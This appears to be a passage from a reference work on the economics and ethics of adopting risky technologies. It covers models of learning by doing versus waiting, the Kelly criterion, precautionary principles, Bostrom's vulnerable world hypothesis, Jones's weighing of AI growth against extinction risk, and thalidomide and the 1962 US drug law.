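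The paradox depends on damage growing with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage fixed in their *Online Appendix*, faster improvement leads to faster adoption. The same happens in the main model for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They think growing damage describes AI better, since a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. This is reasonable for misuse but less obvious for accidents, because a more capable system may make fewer mistakes.

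The delay is also sensitive to the assumed speed of learning. If a disaster would take two years to arrive on average instead of 20, the slower-improving technology would be fully adopted in under 12 years under the same rule. The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate how the rule works, but they are a poor guide to how long to wait for a particular product. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to be cautious about their conclusions, which depend on the model's assumptions. They also call for research into its parameter values, which are very uncertain.

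### When only use reveals the danger

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts the logic of this model but doubts that time alone reveals much. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that some harms depend on how people respond to a technology. For example, generative AI may discourage students by making it harder to assess them, but it may also give them personal tuition in the longer term. A new social media algorithm may look harmless at first but change behaviour once many people use it. Laboratory tests would probably miss these effects or detect only the earliest ones.

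In his model, a single planner chooses how widely society uses a technology in each of two periods. Call the level of use in the first period x, where 0 means no use and 1 means full use. If the technology is harmful, the chance that anyone discovers this by the end of the period is also x. No use brings no knowledge, and full use settles the question. If nothing bad comes to light, the planner lowers the probability of harm from µ to

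µ(1 − x)/(1 − µx)

For instance, a probability of 0.20 falls to 0.11 after a quiet period at half of full use.

Gans then compares learning by doing with learning by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". His table of cases shows how the prospect of learning changes the right amount of use in the first period, compared with the amount that would be right if the planner could not learn at all. A planner is optimistic if they would adopt the technology without learning anything more, and pessimistic if not.

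| How people learn | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| By waiting (lab learning) | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice applies to the bottom right of the table, where laboratory work will produce the knowledge and early use might be impossible to undo. The opposite advice applies to the top left, because use brings both benefits and information, and people can stop if the information is bad. In the top right, the least intuitive case, an optimist limits use of the technology in case the news is bad. A pessimist who would otherwise refuse the technology tries a little of it in case the news is good.

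Gans wrote partly in response to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument on the website of the journal Economic Policy, argues that the reason to pause is to learn about harms during the pause, and that if nobody can do that, only someone who is very worried has reason to stop. In his newspaper column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) expects some effects of AI to be hard to reverse and recommends more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

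His model allows for testing in advance, which he accepts works for medicines, building codes and many physical products because what happens in the laboratory resembles what happens outside it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. The disagreement is therefore about how people discover a given harm, which a decision-maker has to settle separately for each one. The answer may differ between leaks from a chemical plant and the effect of chatbots on teenagers. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model.

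### A worked example

The earlier example, with a benefit of 1, damage of 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, shows how much these assumptions matter. This time the probability of harm, µ, varies, and the question is how high it can go before the planner should refuse to adopt the technology.

If the planner cannot learn anything, each period can be considered separately. Full use is worth 1 − 5µ, which is positive when µ is below 0.20.

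Suppose next that people learn by doing and can withdraw the technology. Full use in the first period is still worth 1 − 5µ, but it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. The planner continues only if it is safe, so the second period is worth 0.9(1 − µ). The total is

1 − 5µ + 0.9(1 − µ) = 1.9 − 5.9µ

This is positive when µ is below 1.9/5.9, or about 0.32. At µ = 0.25, for example, the planner accepts an expected loss of 0.25 in the first period to get information that allows an expected gain of 0.675 in the second. The general limit is (1 + β)b/(d + βb), where b is the benefit, d is the damage and β is the discount factor. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would make the limit 0.46, but the payoffs in the same draft give 0.32.

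If people cannot withdraw the technology, bad news comes too late for whatever share of use they have already begun. The planner can still decide about the rest. When a quiet first period would lead to full use in the second, the total value of starting at level x is

(x + 0.9)(1 − 5µ) + 3.6µx(1 − x)

The first part is what the planner would get from using x now and everything later if no one learned anything. The second part is the value of learning. It contains x because people learn only from use, and 1 − x because what they learn helps only with use they have not yet begun. This value is zero when x is 0 or 1 and largest when x is one half.

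The best starting level is 1/2 + (1 − 5µ)/(7.2µ), up to a maximum of full use. Full use is best when µ is below about 0.12. When µ is 0.20, the planner should start with half of full use, which is worth 0.18, while full use and no use are each worth zero. The best level falls to about 41 per cent of full use as µ approaches 0.23, and above 0.23 the planner should not start at all. It drops suddenly from 41 per cent to nothing because a very small trial would almost never reveal the harm, so the planner would bear a loss and learn almost nothing.

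The draft's formula for the upper limit would give 0.27. At values up to that limit, the planner would expand after a quiet first period. But between 0.23 and 0.27 the plan as a whole loses on average, so the planner should not start. The published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing usually favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

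The example also shows the value of being able to withdraw the technology. At a probability of 0.20, the trial is worth 0.72 if people can undo it and 0.18 if they cannot. A developer or regulator who made the technology withdrawable would therefore gain 0.54, more than half of a full period's benefit.

However, full use may not reveal much, as the long history of leaded petrol shows. If full use in the reversible case had only a 10 per cent chance of revealing the harm within the first period, the limit would fall from 0.32 to about 0.21, hardly higher than with no learning. Gans's case for speed therefore applies to harms that people would notice soon and trace to their cause. For a slow or hidden harm, wider use mainly exposes more people.

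Measures that limit damage raise the limit for a reversible trial, because mistakes do less harm. Cutting the damage from 5 to 3, for example, raises the limit from 0.32 to about 0.49. Gans adds that such measures also make learning by doing less valuable, since there is less harm to avoid. Better protection and faster learning are therefore partly substitutes.

### When one mistake ends the trial

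Both models assume that society survives to act on bad news. The following extension, which is original to this reference, drops that assumption. The benefit is still 1 and the discount factor is still 0.9, but any use of a harmful technology, however small, causes a loss of 1,000 and ends the trial.

Adopting at once is now worth

1 − 1,000µ + 0.9(1 − µ) = 1.9 − 1,000.9µ

This is positive only when µ is below about 0.0019, or roughly one in 530. A smaller trial would not help, because it would give up some of the benefit without reducing the loss. Surviving the trial would still show that the technology was safe, but that knowledge is worth at most 0.9, while finding out that it was unsafe would mean a loss of 1,000.

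Waiting can do much more. Suppose the probability of harm is 1 per cent, so adopting at once has an expected value of about −8.1. A test is available that needs no real use, takes one period, never rejects a safe technology and catches 95 per cent of harmful ones. If the technology passes, the probability of harm falls to

(0.01 × 0.05)/(0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05 per cent. With one period left, use is worthwhile when the probability is below 0.1 per cent, so the planner can adopt. The plan of testing first and adopting after a pass is worth about 0.44. All of that is option value, since without the test the planner would refuse the technology and get nothing.

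Testing first is better even for some technologies that the planner would otherwise have adopted. At a probability of 0.15 per cent, immediate use has an expected value of 0.40, but testing first is worth 0.83. The option to test lowers the limit for immediate adoption from 0.19 per cent to about 0.10 per cent. A regulator who only checked whether the expected benefit was positive would adopt technologies between these two limits without testing them first.

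| Assumption | Highest probability of harm at which any immediate use is right | Right amount of immediate use |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.20 | Full, below the limit |
| Learning by doing, reversible | 0.32 | Full, below the limit |
| Learning by doing, irreversible | 0.23 | Full below 0.12, half at 0.20 |
| Any harmful use costs 1,000, no test | 0.0019 | Full, below the limit |
| Any harmful use costs 1,000, 95% test available | 0.0010 | Full, below the limit |

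The last result depends heavily on the quality of the test. With a prior risk of 1 per cent, a pass justifies adoption only if the test catches at least 90 per cent of harmful technologies, and with a prior risk of 10 per cent, it has to catch more than 99 per cent. Developers can estimate how often a crash test or a drug trial misses a fault by comparing its results with what happened later. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never occurred, so an estimate that a test catches, say, 95 per cent of harmful technologies would have to rest on planted faults, milder cases or judgement.

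### What the models leave out

Neither model includes a race between firms. Gans models only a planner. Acemoglu and Lensman include private firms, but only one representative firm in each sector, and find that it adopts too early because it takes into account only part of the damage to society. They note that firms might also adopt the technology first in the sectors where society should adopt it last, since pervasive disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for a social media company.

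When several companies are developing a technology, waiting may not keep a company's options open unless the others wait too. If one company holds back a product and a rival releases the same thing a month later, the first company loses its sales and the public is exposed anyway. This gives each developer a reason to move early even when all of them would prefer a delay. It strengthens the argument for a rule that binds everyone, but it does not make the technology safer to try.

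Gans observes that rival countries are also tempted to let others go first, because each can learn from the others' experience. He reports a similar problem with developers, who generally have less incentive than society to learn about harms. People may therefore use a technology widely but learn little about it, an outcome that neither model includes.

Both models also leave out the option of switching to a safer version of the technology. When people in the models learn that it is harmful, they stop using it or, if they can't, put up with the damage. In practice they may want to switch, but Gans warns that there may be no safer version. Companies and scientists tend to concentrate on a few designs, as they did with nuclear reactors, where military needs shaped the early choices. By the time a harm appears, the alternatives may be too far behind to replace the main design. Gans recommends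 public funding for designs that are not dominant, which is close to Collingridge's advice to keep several technical options open.

The number of periods matters as well. If a safe technology brought benefits for ever, at the same discount factor, the limit would rise from 0.32 to about 0.71 in the reversible case and from 0.19 per cent to about 1 per cent in the extension. The longer future makes both immediate use and testing more attractive. At a risk of 1 per cent, immediate use would roughly break even, while testing first would be worth about 8.5. Waiting one period gives up a small part of a long stream of benefits, which was also Acemoglu and Lensman's reason for patience with a fast-growing technology. The argument assumes that the loss from failure stays at 1,000, but a loss that wiped out the whole future would grow along with the benefits at stake.

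The most serious weakness is that somebody has to estimate the probability of harm. In the two-period cases with damage of 5, a rough estimate may be enough, since a technology with a 5 per cent risk passes in every case and one with a 50 per cent risk fails in every case. Between about 12 and 32 per cent, the answer depends on whether use is reversible and informative, which is easier to investigate than the probability. The extension requires a more precise estimate. If nine out of ten experts put the risk at zero and the tenth puts it at 2 per cent, their average is 0.2 per cent, which is just above the limit, so one person's opinion decides the outcome.

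Regulators and developers may also disagree about how likely harm is, and developers may not disclose their estimates. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) include this disagreement in a model with testing before release, and find that a tax set to reflect the expected harm no longer produces the best outcome.

Finally, in both models a gamble is as good as its average result, so a small chance of an enormous loss is no worse than a certain small loss of the same expected size. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification, and cite work by the economist Charles Jones on growth and extinction in which people's attitude to risk changes the answer a great deal. In the extension, any extra weight given to an enormous loss has to be included in the figure of 1,000. Someone who thinks the loss is a million times the annual benefit, or that no number can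 express it, would draw the line elsewhere or refuse to decide by multiplying probabilities and losses.

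## Deciding when the worst case should override expected value

The models of trying and waiting value a gamble at its average result. That makes sense when people take many gambles and can survive losing some of them, because gains make up for losses over time. It makes less sense when a single loss could leave nobody to collect the later gains.

### Why good bets can end in ruin

Suppose a gambler has a 75 per cent chance of doubling whatever they stake and a 25 per cent chance of losing it. Each pound staked returns £1.50 on average, so staking everything every time gives the highest expected winnings. After ten bets the expected return is about 58 times the starting money (1.5¹⁰). But the gambler must win all ten bets to keep anything, and the chance of that is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 per cent. The high average comes entirely from that rare case, in which they end up with 1,024 times their starting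 money.

The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the share of wealth to stake so that it grows as fast as possible over a long series of bets:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

Here p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each pound staked. If p is 0.75 and b is 1, the gambler should stake half their money each time.

| Share staked each time | Average result after ten bets | Median result | Chance of ending with less than at the start |
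|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.2 times | 3.4 times | 8% |
| 50% | 9.3 times | 6.4 times | 22% |
| 90% | 41 times | 1.7 times | 47% |
| 100% | 58 times | Nothing | 94% |

A gambler who regularly stakes more than about 84 per cent of their money will become poorer in the long run, even though every bet is in their favour. However large the prize, the formula never recommends staking more than 75 per cent.

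People who worry about extinction sometimes apply this rule to technology. Most inventions are worth trying because the possible losses are limited, and societies have recovered from bad ones such as leaded petrol. A technology that could kill everyone risks losing everything, so good odds are not enough to justify it. If people tried ten technologies that each had an even chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

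The analogy is useful but weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. A gambler risks only the money on the table, but civilisation risks the worst that a technology could do, however little anyone spends on it. One small laboratory that made a mirror bacterium might put far more at risk than a national programme of nuclear power. People can stake half only when they can scale down the harm, for example by trying a product in one city. The Kelly criterion then supports small trials that grow if they go well. If a single release could spread everywhere by itself, people cannot reduce the stake, and they can avoid risking everything only by not going ahead.

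The figure of 1 in 1,024 also assumes that the ten bets are independent. If they all depended on one thing, such as whether governments were competent at safety, the chance of surviving all ten could be as high as one half. For survivable bets, a common cause increases the danger, because losses that a society could absorb one at a time may happen together.

A gambler can also walk away with their money, but a society that refuses a technology still faces pandemics and asteroids, and a rival may develop the technology anyway. The Kelly criterion advises against ever risking everything because it maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which treats losing everything as infinitely bad. But someone who valued every extra pound equally would be right, by their own standards, to stake it all on a favourable bet.

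### The weak and strong precautionary principles

The precautionary principle is the usual legal form of the idea that some harms justify action before there is proof. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, quote the best-known weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under this version, states should not put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is still uncertain. It doesn't specify how much a government should spend or who has to prove what, so a regulator could follow it while allowing almost everything.

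Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, people may not carry out an activity that might cause serious harm until they have shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, came close to this by placing the burden of proof on those who propose an activity.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though scientists do not agree on the probability. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. They also note that the risk is generally thought to be above zero, but this is weak support because the same is true of nearly any activity. A 2022 survey supports them better,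 since over a third of the AI researchers surveyed thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Even if states have such a duty, they would still have to decide whether to meet it with testing, licences or a ban.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal, which also causes serious harm, and going without electricity would be dangerous too. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people look at the risks of just one option. Sunstein put this down partly to psychology. People fear dangers that come easily to mind, dislike a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, and tend to assume that nature is benign.

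He still wanted regulators to consider the worst case, and in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he proposed two narrower principles for doing so. When a harm may be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should be willing to pay to keep the ability to prevent it later, an application of option value. When a harm may be catastrophic, they should take special care to count it in full, because people neglect unlikely disasters and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. He would also let regulators pay for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance.

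If regulators cannot assign probabilities, Sunstein thought they might sometimes use *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Maximin is risky as a general rule because it considers only the worst outcome, so a tiny improvement in that outcome could justify giving up any benefit. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would use it only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcome of the alternatives unacceptable. He also required the outcomes to be realistic. Few technologies meet the condition about gains, since people usually care a great deal about benefits such as new medicines or cheap energy.

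### Keeping precaution for systemic ruin

Taleb and colleagues keep the strong principle's burden of proof but would apply it only when harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin. They would leave everything else to ordinary risk management. For instance, they think there was a reasonable precautionary case against cigarettes before the evidence was conclusive, but that regulators could weigh it against other considerations.

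Their main argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate. If each exposure has a probability p of ruin, the probability of ruin after n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, the cumulative chance of ruin is about 10 per cent after 1,000 exposures, 63 per cent after 10,000 and 90 per cent after 23,000. A person who accepts one such risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat total ruin as if it were inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it.

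The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if people keep taking the risk without making it much smaller. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, the total risk would never exceed about 1 in 5,000. A society that takes one such risk and then stops has run a risk of only 1 in 10,000. The argument is much better against a policy of accepting such risks than against any particular one.

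Taleb and colleagues apply precaution only to harm that is systemic rather than local and has fat rather than thin tails. Harm has thin tails when no single event adds much to the total, and fat tails when one extreme event can outweigh all the others. Human weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion.

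This is their answer to the complaint that precaution would stop people from crossing the road. A pedestrian's mistake kills one person and does not spread, and others may learn from it. By the same reasoning, nobody needs a precautionary policy on the Loch Ness monster, because it could hurt only people at Loch Ness. They leave nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, as long as countries use it on a small enough scale that accidents stay local.

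In their view, genetically modified (GM) crops do call for precaution. The plants can crossbreed with wild relatives, and nobody can then withdraw the new genes. Farmers also grow a few varieties over enormous areas. By 2014, almost 90 per cent of the maize and 94 per cent of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified. Traditional breeders made changes slowly and locally, so a harmful variety would usually die out before it spread. Engineers can move a gene between distant species, and farmers can plant the result across a continent within years.

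Each part of this argument has good replies. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than conventional foods. Taleb and colleagues had already argued that a record without disasters proves little, just as surviving Russian roulette does not show that the gun is safe. That is fair for a short record, but they ask only for "a very long history" and do not specify how much evidence would be enough.

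They also draw too sharp a contrast between genetic engineering and traditional breeding. For decades, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in crops, and most regulators don't treat the results as genetically modified. Conventional crops are also grown as monocultures. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop because farmers had planted conventionally bred hybrids that shared a weakness. This is a good reason to limit dependence on any one variety, genetically modified or not.

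Taleb and colleagues show how a modified gene could spread beyond control, but the biggest gap in their argument is that they don't show how its spread would destroy the food supply or humanity. They think analysts can identify a systemic risk from how connected a system is, without knowing the details of the harm. But many things spread without causing ruin, including weeds and most viruses. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria explained both how the bacteria might spread and why they might kill. GM crops deserve testing and limits on uncontrolled spread, but Taleb and colleagues' argument does not justify treating all of them as a threat of ruin.

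### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A single dangerous technology is easier to restrict than a danger that could come from almost any line of research. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck, and they cannot uninvent a technology.

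His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined world, a ban on nuclear physics would not keep the method secret for long, because students and foreign scientists would work it out. Governments would have to confiscate ordinary materials and watch people closely, and they would probably still lose many cities.

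The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

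Bostrom concludes that general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which software would monitor for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He also doubts that governments could wait until a black ball appeared to set up such a system, because they might have only hours or days to respond.

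These controls are dangerous themselves, and Bostrom lists many of the dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority suppress everyone else. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better system. That could be an existential catastrophe by his 2002 definition, because it could permanently curtail humanity's potential. He therefore offers no overall verdict. He argues only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for stronger controls, and that its weight should be roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

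That probability alone does not settle the matter, even for someone who cares only about catastrophe. A government able to watch everyone might not use that power as intended, and might develop the dangerous technology itself. If controls cut the risk of devastation from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but created a 9 per cent risk of an equally bad and permanent tyranny, they would make the world slightly less safe. Taleb and colleagues similarly warn that interventions to prevent ruin can create new systemic risks. They prefer to remove the source of danger or put up barriers that stop harm from spreading.

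Bostrom also discusses narrower measures with fewer dangers. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain biology laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needed a machine to make it. Researchers could put more effort into detecting disease outbreaks and avoid work that makes uranium easier to enrich. He calls this last idea, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, *differential technological development*. It works only if people have some idea of how dangerous a technology is before they invent it, which the split approach also assumes.

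Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes a rough opposite to that hypothesis, the "friendly world hypothesis" that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without extraordinary controls. He treats the two hypotheses as the ends of a range, and thinks many disputes about existential risk arise from where people place themselves on it. He wants to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions and open science without exposing people to irreversible catastrophe, but admits he struggles to say how.

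### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones directly weighs extinction against prosperity, which a precautionary rule avoids doing. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each year that people use it. He says his risk figures are made up and uses them to show which assumptions matter.

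The rule is to keep using the AI until

v(c) = g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones estimates v(c) at about 6 in the United States, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000. As people become richer, they value life more highly relative to extra consumption. With g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, they should stop once v(c) reaches 10.

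How soon people should stop using the AI depends on their risk aversion, which Jones represents by γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra consumption quickly loses its value, and they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have accepted a 4 per cent risk. When γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years and accept a risk of about 2 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not use the AI in any of these cases.

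Kelly's gambler also values money by its logarithm (a γ of 1), but would never risk everything, because having no money is infinitely bad on that scale. Jones instead sets the value of being dead at zero, so extinction costs people their remaining good years, a large but finite loss. "Risk-averse" can therefore describe both someone who refuses any risk of ruin and someone who accepts a one-in-three chance of it.

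In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting, with and without a medical benefit that cuts the annual death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
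| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk when γ is 2 or more, because consumption can raise welfare only up to a limit. In Jones's figures for a γ of 2, annual welfare is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite consumption. Raising welfare from 6 to 7 at once would justify a risk of up to one in seven if it would otherwise stay at 6. But ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would deliver about half of that gain anyway, which reduces the largest justifiable risk to 7.1 per cent.

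Longer lives matter much more, since they are a gain of the same kind as the loss. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at a γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if the technology doesn't lengthen lives. If it does, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because many more future people would also live longer.

These limits apply to a choice between adopting the AI now and never adopting it. If people could have the same cures ten years later at a lower risk, adopting now should be compared with waiting, and Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced. His model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the limits. People may also value the gains differently,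 since the poor have more to gain from higher consumption than the rich.

The model shows that someone who wants to decide by the worst case has to consider the deaths a technology might prevent as well as the money it might make, but it does not show that a 30 per cent risk of extinction is reasonable.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

If an enormous loss can override expected value, anyone can try to stop a technology by imagining a large enough disaster. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive is an expected loss of eight lives, comparable to many ordinary hazards. If extinction would also prevent the lives of 10¹⁶ future people, the expected loss rises to 10 million lives. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction and the number of future people, neither of which anyone can check. Philosophers call a similar problem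 Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger talks someone out of their wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

Taleb and colleagues are especially open to this objection because they treat ruin as infinitely harmful. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so even the faintest chance of ruin outweighs every benefit. But a ban could also lead to ruin, for example by stopping research that would have produced a vaccine against a lethal pandemic. If allowing a technology and banning it both have infinite expected harm, we cannot use expected harm to choose between them. Taleb and colleagues avoid this result by treating some risks as practically zero, so they too need a way to decide which risks to ignore.

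One proposal is to let the worst case override expected value only when there is a credible mechanism, meaning a chain of causes from the technology to the catastrophe that is consistent with known science and experts can examine step by step. This rule would have allowed the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

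The absence of a disaster in nature is only limited evidence that a technology is safe. Nielsen points out that random natural processes have tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a scientist who understands the subject can search directly for a dangerous one. Billions of years of natural collisions are good evidence that a collider is safe, but the absence of mirror bacteria from nature is weak evidence about what would happen if someone built one.

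Requiring a mechanism also means regulators will miss dangers nobody has thought of. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, where fire is unknown. Once its inhabitants learned to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, they could start a fire that spread across the planet, though the idea would have seemed absurd a year earlier. No workable rule can prevent every disaster of this kind, but regulators can ask for research into possible mechanisms before anyone takes a step that is hard to reverse.

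Another limit is to compare the catastrophe with the risks of going without the technology, using the same standard of evidence for both. If speculation that a technology could cause a disaster is enough to support a ban, equally speculative claims that it could prevent one should be enough to oppose the ban. This answers Sunstein's complaint about looking at only one side. The two sides will not always balance, because one may have much better evidence for its mechanism, or there may be a safer way to get the benefits.

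Regulators might also ignore any probability below a fixed threshold, but the threshold would have to apply to the total risk from all similar projects over time. Otherwise, people could divide a large risk into many small ones. If regulators ignored risks of just under 1 in 10,000, for example, 10,000 projects could each pass and together create a risk of ruin of about 63 per cent.

Even when the worst case should determine policy, it justifies only the measures needed to remove it. Mirror bacteria meet these conditions fairly well, since the proposed mechanism is detailed and a ban on making complete organisms would still allow most of the useful research. GM crops as a class do not meet them, but a regulator could still apply stricter rules to a plant or insect engineered to spread a gene through a wild population.

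## Counting the costs of too much caution and of too little

Few technologies could credibly lead to ruin. For the rest, a regulator has to compare the harm a restriction would prevent with the benefits it would take away. The regulator can err by restricting something safe, which is a *false positive*, or by permitting something harmful, which is a *false negative*.

The harm from too little caution is usually easier to see than the harm from too much, because it leaves identifiable victims. If a drug injures a child, the parents know, newspapers can print a photograph, and politicians can ask who approved the drug. If a child dies because a useful drug is still waiting for approval, or because no company thought it worth developing, the parents have no reason to blame the regulator. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to delay. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks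 in the Modern World*, an essay from an American group that campaigns against regulation, argues that US agencies are held responsible for the risks of new products but not for the risks of stagnation. It proposes an ombudsman in each agency to argue for early approval, and an audit of the losses from delay whenever an agency approves a product.

This bias can also work against caution. Leaded petrol harmed millions of people, most of whom had no injury they could identify, and air pollution kills mainly through heart and lung diseases that also have other causes. Agencies may also avoid acknowledging a hazard. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite research on the reasons: the public would then expect the agencies to act and might ask why they had not acted sooner, while industry might accuse them of causing hysteria.

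### Thalidomide and the American drug law of 1962

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it, often for morning sickness. The drug damaged embryos in the first weeks of pregnancy. About 10,000 babies were born with missing or shortened limbs or other injuries, and many soon died. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia connected it with the injuries.

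In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The company that wanted to sell it had still given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials, and at least 17 American babies suffered injuries. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people and required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. They also removed the FDA's 180-day deadline for objecting to a new drug.

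Thalidomide is a strong argument for checking drugs before sale but a weaker one for the new requirement, because Kelsey had already blocked the drug under the old law and it did work as a sedative.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to calculate what the requirement had cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year in 1951–62, but only 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To test whether the law caused the drop, he fitted a statistical model to the years up to 1962, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if nothing had changed. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the law was responsible. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

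The decline would have been welcome if the missing drugs would have been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had misled doctors about the older drugs, they would have learned from experience and prescribed them less. But sales of those drugs held up over the four years after launch, so he concluded that few had been useless. He then estimated the lost *consumer surplus*, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay above the actual price. By his figures, the law cost patients $300–400 million a year in drugs that never appeared and about $50 million in higher prices. Even on pessimistic assumptions it saved them only $100–150 million on ineffective drugs, and he thought the true saving was less than half of that. The net loss equalled a 5–10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

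Supporters sometimes overstated the result. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, described the $300–400 million as the cost of sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. Peltzman had estimated what buyers would have paid and had not counted deaths.

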